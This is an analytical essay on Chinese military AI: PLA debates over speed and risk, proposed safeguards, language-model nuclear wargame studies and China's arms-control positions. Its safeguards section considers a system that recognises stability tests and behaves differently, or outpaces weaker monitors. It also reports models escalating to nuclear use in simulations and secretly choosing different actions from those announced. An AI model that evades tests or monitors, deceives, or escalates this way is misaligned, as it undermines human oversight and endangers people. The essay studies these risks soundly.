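Xi told the PLA to build its intelligentized system "gradually", but many Chinese military writers want to move faster. They seldom say how much risk they would accept. In their November 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, for example, Sheng, Liang and Song would require new systems to pass a stability test before the PLA used them, but they set no pass mark. Writers show their tolerance for risk mainly through whether they think it worse to rely on AI before it is ready or to face an enemy that already has it.

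### The case for speed

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the CMC, who called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". Overtaking on a curve is dangerous, so the image suggests a willingness to accept risk. An army that expects to lose with its existing weapons has good reason to gamble on new ones, while the leading army would prefer no change. By that logic, the PLA should become less willing to gamble as its ordinary ships, missiles and aircraft improve.

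Sheng, Liang and Song are more worried about falling behind. They write that all the major powers are racing to put AI into reconnaissance and command, and that each wants to avoid an obvious gap in capability. They also think only better AI can cope with the changes AI brings to the battlefield, because drone swarms are too unpredictable for a force that relies on plans made in advance. Their slogan is 以智克智, roughly "use intelligence to defeat intelligence". This argument is convincing for air defence, where a battery without such software could lose in minutes, but less convincing for a headquarters, which could go on using human planners for another year while engineers tested the software.

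The war in Iran gave Chinese writers who wanted faster military adoption of AI some evidence from combat, so they no longer had to rely on forecasts. On 23 April 2026 a *PLA Daily* commentary said the American and Israeli campaign was the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning strikes and assessing the results. The commentary called AI a "core engine" of change in warfare and its rapid conversion to combat use "inevitable", according to Liu's article in the South China Morning Post. The campaign showed that a modern force could use AI at every step against a much weaker enemy, but not how often the AI was wrong or whether the attackers would have done worse without it.

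*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found military researchers worried that American AI could help to locate and strike the country's nuclear missiles. If the United States could find all the launchers, it might destroy them before China could retaliate. That is a strong reason to want better AI for early warning, but a false alarm would also do the most harm there. One article in Bresnick's study warned against using AI in early warning or nuclear command because people can't follow its reasoning well enough.

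### What the cautious writers fear

Bresnick's study is the most detailed account of Chinese doubts about military AI, though it covers the years before chatbots became common. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and looked most closely at the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or using it. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at non-PLA universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

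Many of these authors didn't trust the technology. They described the AI of the time as "weak", suited to specific tasks with clear limits and unable to handle abstract ideas or tell soldiers from civilians. They thought officers would be reluctant to follow a recommendation that nobody could explain, and some feared that losing control of a system could escalate a conflict.

They also worried about data. China had not fought a war for over four decades, and its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of combat. Writers at the naval academy in Dalian complained that the military still kept some of its data on paper. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label correctly, because the enemy would be trying to deceive whoever collected it. An enemy might also poison the data by adding false examples so that a system would learn the wrong lesson.

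Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Most of those Bresnick cites also expected new technologies to make pre-emptive strikes and arms races more likely. They still seemed to favour developing these technologies, because they saw them as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

The study can't show how common these doubts were, because Bresnick chose the 59 articles for their discussion of obstacles, and the other 71 may express more confidence. Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, since openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. This is sensible, but an engineer may recommend more research on sensors just to get funding for it.

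Some of the doubts are now out of date. Few people would still say that AI can't handle abstract ideas, and PLA units have been asking for DeepSeek's models since 2025. Newer Chinese warnings are often about models that people believe too easily, such as the sycophantic ones in Liu's June 2026 report. Hallucinations are dangerous for the same reason. According to TechSpot's *Military articles* page, American forces nearly attacked a Chinese vessel after a chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as materials for nuclear weapons. The page gives few details, but an officer could easily act on a false report that was fluent and specific.

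Other doubts have persisted. Sheng, Liang and Song write that even a system's developers can't fully understand how it reaches a decision. The PLA might therefore fail to notice a wrong judgement in time, struggle to find the cause of a failure, and be unable to say who was responsible. The data problem may have worsened, if Lim is right that frightened officers are more likely to file false reports.

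Sheng, Liang and Song also worry about failures that spread. Suppose an enemy has poisoned the data behind one radar's software, so that it classifies a cheap decoy as a cruise missile. The radar reports forty missiles to the shared air picture, and three batteries fire their interceptors at the decoys. The logistics software detects that the batteries are running out and sends them the reserves of a neighbouring sector, where the real attack then arrives. Only the radar's software was at fault; the rest of the system worked correctly, but it acted on false information too quickly for anyone to question it.

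The PLA's caution also extends to everyday uses of AI. He and Chen (2026), in *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口* (roughly, "don't let your 'AI helper' become a leak"), describe a soldier in an armed police unit in Guangxi who wanted a chatbot to improve his training plan. He was about to type in the unit's standards for a five-kilometre armed run when his platoon leader stopped him. The soldier offered to delete the app, but the platoon leader told him to keep it and ask only about general methods, such as how to breathe while running. The unit has since issued a card listing ten things to think about before using AI and ten to check before typing anything in. *PLA Daily* printed the story to set an example, so it is better evidence of the approved attitude, which is to keep using AI and add rules, than of how soldiers usually behave.

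### Would the November safeguards work on a smarter machine?

Sheng, Liang and Song take the same approach to weapons and command systems. They propose safeguards, some to deal with opaque software and others to stop failures from spreading, but don't suggest slowing down. These safeguards would be reasonable for the AI that armies have now, but several rely on people recognising mistakes, which would be harder if the machine were more capable than its reviewers.

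| Safeguard | Use with present systems | Use with a system more capable than its reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Stability tests before fielding | Reject software that behaves erratically | Limited, since it might recognise a test and behave differently afterwards |
| Traceable outputs | Help engineers find the step that went wrong | Depends on whether the record is honest and people can follow it |
| Human review points | Let an officer reject a bad plan | Good for simple facts, poor for strategy |
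| Handover to people at low confidence | Catches cases that the system finds difficult | Misses confident mistakes and hidden doubts |
| Distributed networks and isolation of faults | Keep one failure from spreading | Still useful, unless every unit runs the same model |

Human review would keep some of its value because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An officer who couldn't judge a whole campaign plan could still see that one of its targets was a hospital. But the officer could not tell whether an odd-looking manoeuvre was a mistake or a good idea that no human would have had.

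Having the system hand decisions to people when its confidence is low creates another problem. The system would keep the easy decisions and pass on the hardest ones, often with only seconds left. If people were worse judges than the system, they would be deciding the cases they were most likely to get wrong. A responsible person would still be in charge, but the decisions might not be any better.

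The measures against spreading failures would hold up best, because they limit what each part can do without requiring anyone to understand how it works. Sheng, Liang and Song want to replace command systems linked in a chain with a mesh, and to separate sensing, decision and strike functions into modules that other platforms can take over. A very capable planning module would be less dangerous without direct access to the launchers than if it controlled them. But they also want an AI monitor to detect and isolate faults automatically. A monitor less capable than the system it checked would have the same trouble as a human reviewer.

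The human checks all take time, and Sheng, Liang and Song want AI partly because it speeds up decisions. They don't say whether the checks or speed should take priority when the two conflict. A commander under attack would be tempted to switch off the review points first, since they cause the most delay and their benefit is invisible when nothing goes wrong.

### Language models in imaginary wars

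Rong and Hu attributed a nuclear wargame to Cornell. They were probably referring to the experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), although none of those researchers worked at Cornell.

Rivera and colleagues set up eight imaginary countries, loosely based on real ones, and had one language model play all of them in each run. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. They didn't tell the models it was a simulation.

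All five models escalated, sometimes very suddenly, and tended to build up their forces even when nobody had attacked them. Nuclear use was much less common, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose it. In the neutral situation, it made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 7 per cent of those of GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Rong and Hu's example was accurate but selective, since the highest rate by far came from a model that Rivera and colleagues considered unrepresentative of those in public use.

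A year later, Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they reduced its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1 to nearly zero, its average escalation score fell by 48 per cent. When they instead told the model to think about de-escalation before acting, and left the temperature unchanged, the score fell by 57 per cent and the model launched no nuclear strikes. They concluded that it was too early to call for restrictions on such models. But if an instruction can make a model less likely to escalate, other text in its input can presumably make it more likely to, and the reports that reach a headquarters in a crisis will be full of alarming language.

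The models in Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, were newer and more aggressive. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, they announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could be different. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model made even a small concession.

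GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a problem for theorists who want AI because modern battles leave no time to think.

Panda and Reddie argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that a game between language models shows how the models behave, not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They think the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Strategists have written far more about threats than about backing down, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter each other. This is a good objection to using the games to forecast a war between human leaders, but a weaker one if those leaders ask the models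 for advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but militaries already use such models to support decisions.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested the advice of eight models directly, four of them Chinese. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each model to choose among several options for a real country. Each model answered every version of every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. The rate for nuclear use is far lower than Payne's results might suggest. Payne's models made decisions over many turns and faced the consequences of their earlier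 choices, while these models answered one question at a time.

DeepSeek's model and Zhipu's GLM recommended nuclear threats most often, but ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, chose nuclear options least often. The developer's nationality therefore doesn't explain much. DeepSeek was also the least consistent, giving the same answer all five times to only a quarter of the escalation questions. On 42 per cent of those questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. When the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points.

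A stability test like the one Sheng, Liang and Song propose would probably reject that version of DeepSeek as an adviser in a nuclear crisis. But it might well approve Gemini, which was the most consistent of the eight on escalation and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons. An army needs to test what a system recommends as well as how consistently it recommends it.

These figures may not hold for a Chinese headquarters, because Jensen and colleagues asked all their questions in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models decided whether to launch a nuclear attack and only the language varied. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese. The PLA would have to run its own tests in Chinese on the models it had adapted.

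### Why a cautious army might hurry

Even an army that took all these dangers seriously might field AI too early if it thought its rival was about to field its own. Suppose two armies, Red and Blue, each have a system that performs well in exercises but has not finished testing. Each must decide whether to wait or field the system now, without knowing what the other will do. The scores below are invented. Red's is listed first, and higher is better.

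| | Blue waits | Blue fields now |
|---|---|---|
| **Red waits** | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| **Red fields now** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

Red is cautious and would rather both sides wait (8) than gain a lead with a system that might attack the wrong target (6). But if Blue fields its system and Red does not, Red could lose a war in the first hour (0). If both field their systems, an accident is quite likely, but Red can at least fight back (2).

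Let *p* be the probability Red assigns to Blue waiting. Waiting is then worth 8*p* to Red on average, while fielding is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 2. Waiting is better only if 8*p* is greater than 4*p* + 2, so *p* must be more than one half. Once Red thinks Blue will probably field its system, Red does the same, although it would have preferred that neither did. Blue notices Red's preparations and becomes more suspicious. This is the security dilemma that Rong and Hu expected AGI to make worse.

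In 2020 a *PLA Daily* contributor called the AI arms race a prisoner's dilemma, which is a harsher game than the one in the table above. In a prisoner's dilemma, Red would do best by fielding its system alone, with a score of perhaps 10 instead of 6, so it would field the system even if it trusted Blue to wait. In the table, a Red that feels sure Blue will wait has no reason to hurry. Chinese writers who want to "overtake on the curve" seem to reason like Red in a prisoner's dilemma, since they hope to gain a lead. Those who mainly fear a gap in capability are closer to the cautious Red in the table.

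For present-day AI, Red has few doubts left about Blue. The April commentary on Iran told Chinese officers that American forces had already put AI into every stage of an air campaign. An officer who believed that would set *p* close to zero, and even a cautious officer would then want to field something. Most of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study thought the United States led in military AI, while American officials worried that China could overtake them.

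An army that could survive a first strike would have less reason to hurry. If hidden missiles or good defences raised Red's score for waiting while Blue fields from 0 to 1, Red would wait as long as it saw more than a one-in-three chance that Blue would wait too. Fears about American AI finding China's missiles have the opposite effect, making waiting look more dangerous even to someone who does not want to attack first.

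Real armies also have more than two choices. The PLA can try an immature system in one unit, as it seems to do through its many small contracts, and learn from the failures before relying on the system more widely. This works less well for systems that control strategic weapons, because a single failure could be disastrous.

### If the race were for AGI

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, considers how competition between the United States and China would change if AGI were imminent or already existed. Stokes calls the analysis "informed speculation" and doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. The report lists five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: faster economic growth, control over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control, and political effects that follow from the other four.

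According to CNAS, the country that built AGI first would not automatically dominate its rival. It would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might not always succeed. This weakens the case for haste, because if an army needed years to turn AGI into better weapons and plans, its rival would have time to respond and would not lose everything by waiting.

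The report divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. The second phase may be the most dangerous, because the country that is behind could think it was about to lose its last chance to act. CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to work out when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. An American planner might consider these ordinary precautions, but a Chinese planner would have good reason to see them as a threat. Rong and Hu's advice to guard against a surprise attack with AGI could look just as threatening to American planners.

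The phases might also blur together, because AGI might arrive gradually or in secret. Governments would then have to guess at each other's progress as well as their intentions. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. The two dangers are hard to separate, since a government that can't tell how close its rival is to AGI has a reason to race.

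China may not have entered such a race. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Chinese military writers have therefore not had to decide how much risk they would accept for AGI. The military's engineers may be poorly prepared for that decision, since Wang and colleagues found little about uncontrolled AI in the technical journals.

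In May 2026 Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such talks could reduce the pressure to hurry if they gave each side reason to believe the other was waiting. That is harder to verify for software than for missiles, because a model still in testing and one already in service can look the same from outside.

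## What rules does China propose for military AI, and do they bind its own forces?

International rules could reduce the pressure to hurry if each army had reason to think its rival was following them. Chinese diplomats have proposed rules for military AI since 2016, calling for caution, restraint and human control of weapons. But most of these proposals come from the Foreign Ministry, which does not command the PLA. Commitments made by diplomats apply to PLA units only if the CMC turns them into orders.

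### The weapons China would ban

The longest-running talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In December 2016, China said at the talks that it supported a legally binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons. Its next paper, in April 2018, did not repeat that support and described the weapons very narrowly, as Elsa Kania pointed out in Lawfare that year.

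Days later, the Chinese delegation called for a ban after all, but only on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that it did not support a ban on developing or producing them. On the day of the delegation's announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). The contest was compatible with the proposed ban, which would have let China build such swarms but not fight with them. Such a ban would do little to reassure a rival, because an army that already had the weapons could use them within hours of deciding to ignore the treaty.

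In a working paper of July 2022, China (2022) divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which a treaty could prohibit, and acceptable ones, which countries should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these features:

1. It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
2. No person intervenes or controls it at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
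5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested a treaty against weapons with all five features. Few armies would want one, since a weapon that attacks anything and that nobody can stop endangers its owner. The fourth feature alone would make a weapon illegal, because the laws of war forbid attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. The imaginary swarm that learned overnight to recognise decoys would fall outside the ban for two reasons. It attacks only what it takes to be missile launchers, and an officer with a working radio can call it off.

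Under China's scheme, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. Some weapons are neither acceptable nor unacceptable. For example, if an enemy jams a swarm's radio link, the swarm is no longer acceptable because nobody can suspend it, but it is not unacceptable either because it still chooses its targets. China did not explain how to treat such weapons. It left countries to regulate acceptable weapons "based on their own national situation".

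The 2022 paper leaves room for changes, since China described its list as "not limited to" the five features and asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. But if a weapon must have every feature on the list to be banned, a longer list would ban fewer weapons. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post, calls the 2018 version of the definition "somewhat narrow". Under that version, a weapon needed all five features to count as a lethal autonomous weapon at all. The 2022 paper was a small advance because China now accepted that less extreme weapons also need regulation.

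China's main papers on military AI do not use the term AGI, and the fifth feature is the closest they come to it. A weapon controlled by an AGI could well develop abilities that nobody expected. But China wanted the talks to cover only "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". An AGI that planned a campaign from a headquarters would carry no payload, so the rules would not cover it, although it could influence far more killing than any single drone. The same is true of the decision-support software that the PLA is buying now.

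### What the position papers ask for

China's broadest set of proposals is the Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, described it as the country's first position paper on the subject. It covers military AI in general, so it applies to headquarters software. The ministry asked countries to keep weapon systems under human control, ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and treat a human as the "final subject of responsibility". It also asked them not to seek "absolute military advantage" and to avoid premature use of technologies that might have serious consequences.

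Several of these requests conflict with what PLA writers want. Zhang, Zhu and Chen's swarm is supposed to keep fighting after the enemy cuts its communications, when nobody could suspend it. Making the drones stop when they lose contact would resolve the conflict but defeat the purpose of their design. Fu Wanjuan of NUDT hoped to open a "new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. A country left behind might not distinguish such a gap from an absolute advantage, although a diplomat could argue that the two differ.

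The meaning of China's request that nobody use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony also depends on who applies it. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it would probably not describe an attack on the island as starting a war against another country.

Later papers give less detail. The Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023) has one sentence about military AI, which asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. Elsewhere it asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The following month, a defence ministry spokesman also called for a prudent and responsible approach, as Jiang Chenglong reported in *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI* (2023). The spokesman addressed all countries, "especially major powers", which includes China as well as the United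 States.

In April 2025 China sent the United Nations a document on military AI, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025). It repeats the demand for human control of weapons and proposes testing AI systems according to their risk. But it leaves out two of the most practical requests in the 2021 paper, being able to suspend a weapon at any time and avoiding premature use. An inspector could have tried to check the first by asking to see how a weapon is switched off. The omission may only be for brevity, since the document cites the 2021 paper with approval.

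China has not added a stricter commitment since. The ministry's list, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, includes two later documents from 2025, an action plan on AI governance and an initiative on international cooperation. Neither has a title about military matters. According to Sputnik, Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, told a UN committee on 8 October 2026 that China favours military AI that is peaceful, just, reliable and controllable. Sun added that each country has the right to choose its own path in developing AI.

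### What China has agreed to

Since 2023, summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started by the Netherlands and South Korea, have produced three non-binding declarations. China endorsed only the first. The table compares China's choices at the summits and on nuclear weapons with those of the United States.

| Date | Statement or vote | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | REAIM "Call to Action", The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
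| September 2024 | REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| November 2024 | Xi-Biden statement on nuclear use | Agreed | Agreed |
| November 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Abstained | Voted against |
| February 2026 | REAIM "Pathways to Action", A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China and the United States have both become less willing to sign such declarations. The 2026 declaration was the first without the support of either, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a Singapore research school. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 endorsing countries, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul document.

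Li Chijiang of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation in A Coruña. According to the ministry's account, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China "will advance military intelligentization", keep out of an AI arms race and maintain "policy transparency". The account did not explain why China had refused to sign the declaration. Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, suggested that China objected to vague principles such as "responsible use" and to rules that would preserve the lead of countries that started early. The complaint about vagueness is hard to take seriously when China's own formula is "prudent and responsible". Jin's other explanation is more believable. Jin wrote that China is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it without unreasonable rules.

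China's most specific commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement that can't be verified, and it covers only that final decision. An AI could still run the early-warning system, and a false alarm of incoming missiles might leave Xi little real choice.

A year later, a UN resolution raised the risks of putting AI into the wider system of nuclear command, control and communications. The committee vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the opponents, but not China. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution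 or abstained, so China must have abstained. China was therefore less hostile to the resolution than most nuclear powers, but unwilling to go much beyond what Xi had agreed with Biden.

### Who blocked the treaty

In September 2026, Xinhua relayed a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards from the draft text on the last day of negotiations in Geneva. The deleted passages required AI weapons to work predictably and reliably, and required people to review targets identified by AI before a strike. Each country had brought around ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Xinhua's story did not mention what the Chinese delegation had done.

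The CCW's review conference in November then failed to open treaty negotiations. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The delegates agreed instead to "elaborate" an "instrument" whose legal status remains open. Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributed the weak result to opposition from countries such as the United States and Russia.

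Neither account names China among the countries that blocked the plan, which counts in China's favour. But the CCW works by consensus, so China could support a treaty in public and rely on others to stop it. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW the most appropriate place to discuss these weapons and supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", without defining the conditions. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW a month later, called for consensus and for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. It gave about as much space to clearing landmines as to AI, and proposed no new limits on autonomous weapons.

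### How the military press describes governance

*PLA Daily* has published several articles on AI governance in 2026, but they say little about weapons. On 29 July, Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua wrote in the newspaper about Xi's remark at the World AI Conference that AI is like a horse that must run both fast and steadily. They praised China's new rules on labelling AI-generated content and on ethics reviews for AI research, but admitted that existing rules lack detail and lag behind the technology, and called for a dedicated AI law. The dangers they listed were biased algorithms, poisoned data and deepfakes. They didn't discuss what rules the PLA itself should follow.

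Wen and Yang wrote that AI safety is ultimately a technical problem that only technical progress can solve. They proposed using "intelligence to control intelligence" (以智控智), almost the same slogan that Sheng, Liang and Song later used for fighting an enemy's AI. They also wanted developers to build ethical limits into the technology from the start. This approach is useful if engineers know how to build in such limits, but it does not settle who sets them.

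Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Science was more direct about military dangers in PLA Daily on 15 September. He was writing for the opening of the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference that China hosts in Beijing. He warned that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgements and that losing control of autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. He quoted a vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who had called at an earlier forum for binding international rules, and a UNESCO expert who had compared the threat from militarised AI to that from nuclear weapons. Xie described a consensus among participants that military AI must remain under human control and effective international rules.

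Xie attributes the strongest demands in his article to foreigners, a habit Metcalf noticed in PLA writing on ethics. Xie credits China with several governance initiatives but mentions no rule that the PLA follows. Still, he is a military researcher writing in Chinese, and he warns any officer who reads the article that losing control of autonomous systems could make a war worse. This suggests that the warning is not just diplomatic language for foreigners.

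Civilian publications have gone further. In January, *People's Daily* published a conversation with Zeng Yi on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carried an essay warning that frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, already show signs of escaping human constraints. Xie was worried about autonomous systems slipping out of control in a conflict, which could happen through a fault or a lost radio signal, while the *Qiushi* essay describes something closer to a model that resists its limits.

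According to Zvezda, a Russian military broadcaster, State Security Minister Chen Yixin said that AI was turning from a secondary element into the main player on the battlefield. Zvezda presented this as a warning, in a story about the fear of uncontrollable AI, but the remark itself is about how important AI has become and could also support buying more of it.

Rong and Hu raised the same concern in *PLA Daily* almost two years before the *Qiushi* essay, so military writers can discuss the subject. The 2026 articles by Wen, Yang and Xie do not discuss it. The *Qiushi* essay may still make the subject easier to write about, because military authors can now cite a journal that has the Party's authority.

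### What binds the PLA at home

China has many rules on AI, but the best known deal with civilian activity. The labelling rules that Wen and Yang praised, for example, cover AI-generated content and do not govern when an air-defence unit's software may fire. In related fields, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law leave the protection of military networks and data to rules made by the CMC. A future AI law could easily leave military AI to the CMC as well.

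Civilian rules may affect the PLA indirectly. Companies that sell language models to the PLA must follow these rules when they serve the public, and a unit that downloads a DeepSeek model gets whatever restrictions the company has trained into it. But the unit can then retrain the model, and filters that stop a chatbot from insulting officials have little to do with whether a model picks the right target.

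International law does require China to check whether each new weapon would break the laws of war, because China is a party to the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. But China doesn't have to publish the results, and outsiders can't tell how the PLA handles weapons whose software changes after review, or whether it reviews planning software at all.

China has published no detailed policy on autonomous weapons comparable to the Pentagon's directive. The American rules are changing and may be weakening. Xinhua noted that the 2023 version of the directive contains several provisions like the ones American diplomats removed in Geneva, and that President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026. The new version had not appeared by late September. The directive's publication does not prove that American forces follow it, but it lets outsiders see when the rules change.

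PLA researchers have proposed parts of a similar system. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, argued that AI models cannot take responsibility for actions, so their users need clear accountability mechanisms. Sheng, Liang and Song wanted stability tests. If the CMC has turned such proposals into regulations, it has not made them public, although Li Chijiang's delegation promised "policy transparency" in February. China could keep that promise without revealing weapons secrets by publishing who must approve a weapon's use and what tests it must pass.

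### The missing articles on "politically reliable" AI

Wang and colleagues found that the PLA's journals did not discuss how to make military AI loyal to the Party, though loyalty is the rule one would most expect the PLA to have. In the same period, civilian departments did act to protect the PLA's reputation from AI. Their rules on AI-generated content include some that punish output that defames the PLA or damages its image.

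The PLA may take AI loyalty for granted, as the researchers suggest, because every model on the Chinese market already has to follow political rules. The subject may also be too sensitive for a journal. An author who proposed a test for disloyal AI would have to admit that a system approved by the PLA might be disloyal, and officers have lost their careers over doubts about loyalty. Or the research might exist but be classified. The lack of published research is consistent with all three explanations, so it is poor evidence for any one of them.

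"Politically reliable" can also mean different things for a chatbot and a command system. A chatbot is reliable if it gives the approved answers about Taiwan or the Party's history, which a censor can check by asking it. A command system would need to follow only lawful orders from the Party's chain of command. Civilian content rules address only the first kind of reliability, so a planning model could answer every question about Party history as approved and still help any officer with the password plan a mutiny.

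AGI would make the second kind much more important, because the system could act on its own understanding of what the Party wanted. Concern about loyalty may therefore lead the PLA to work on the alignment problem before concern about ethics does.

### Is the diplomacy sincere?

Chinese leaders probably mean some of what their diplomats propose. Military researchers fear that American AI could help find China's nuclear missiles, and a rule against seeking absolute advantage would make China safer if the United States obeyed it. Human control also suits the Party, which does not want weapons acting without its permission. China has repeated its demand for human control since 2021, to its own officers as well as to foreigners, and it abstained in a vote on nuclear command when the United States and Russia voted no.

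The opposite argument is that the rules mostly constrain other countries. China would ban a type of weapon that hardly anyone would build, allow the development of all others, and let each country regulate itself. Its request that countries give up "absolute military advantage" would constrain the leading power more than the one catching up. China also uses several of the papers to argue for access to technology. In 2021 the Foreign Ministry wanted countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science, and in 2023 it opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which reads like a complaint about American chip controls. Kania saw "strategic ambiguity" and an "apparent preference for optionality" in China's position in 2018, and its record since then supports her.

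These two accounts are fairly compatible. Governments usually propose rules they can easily keep, and China can sincerely want human control of nuclear decisions while protecting its freedom to build swarms. The sceptics better explain the proposals on autonomous weapons, because if China were sincerely concerned about them, it would have proposed a definition that covered weapons people actually want. The sincere reading is stronger on nuclear use, since an accidental nuclear war would be as bad for China as for anyone else.

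China could give better evidence of its sincerity without waiting for a treaty. In its 2021 paper, China asked every country to ensure that people can suspend a weapon at any time. If the CMC published an order applying that rule to the PLA's own drones, it would have to give up swarms that keep fighting after losing contact, or at least explain when they are exempt.
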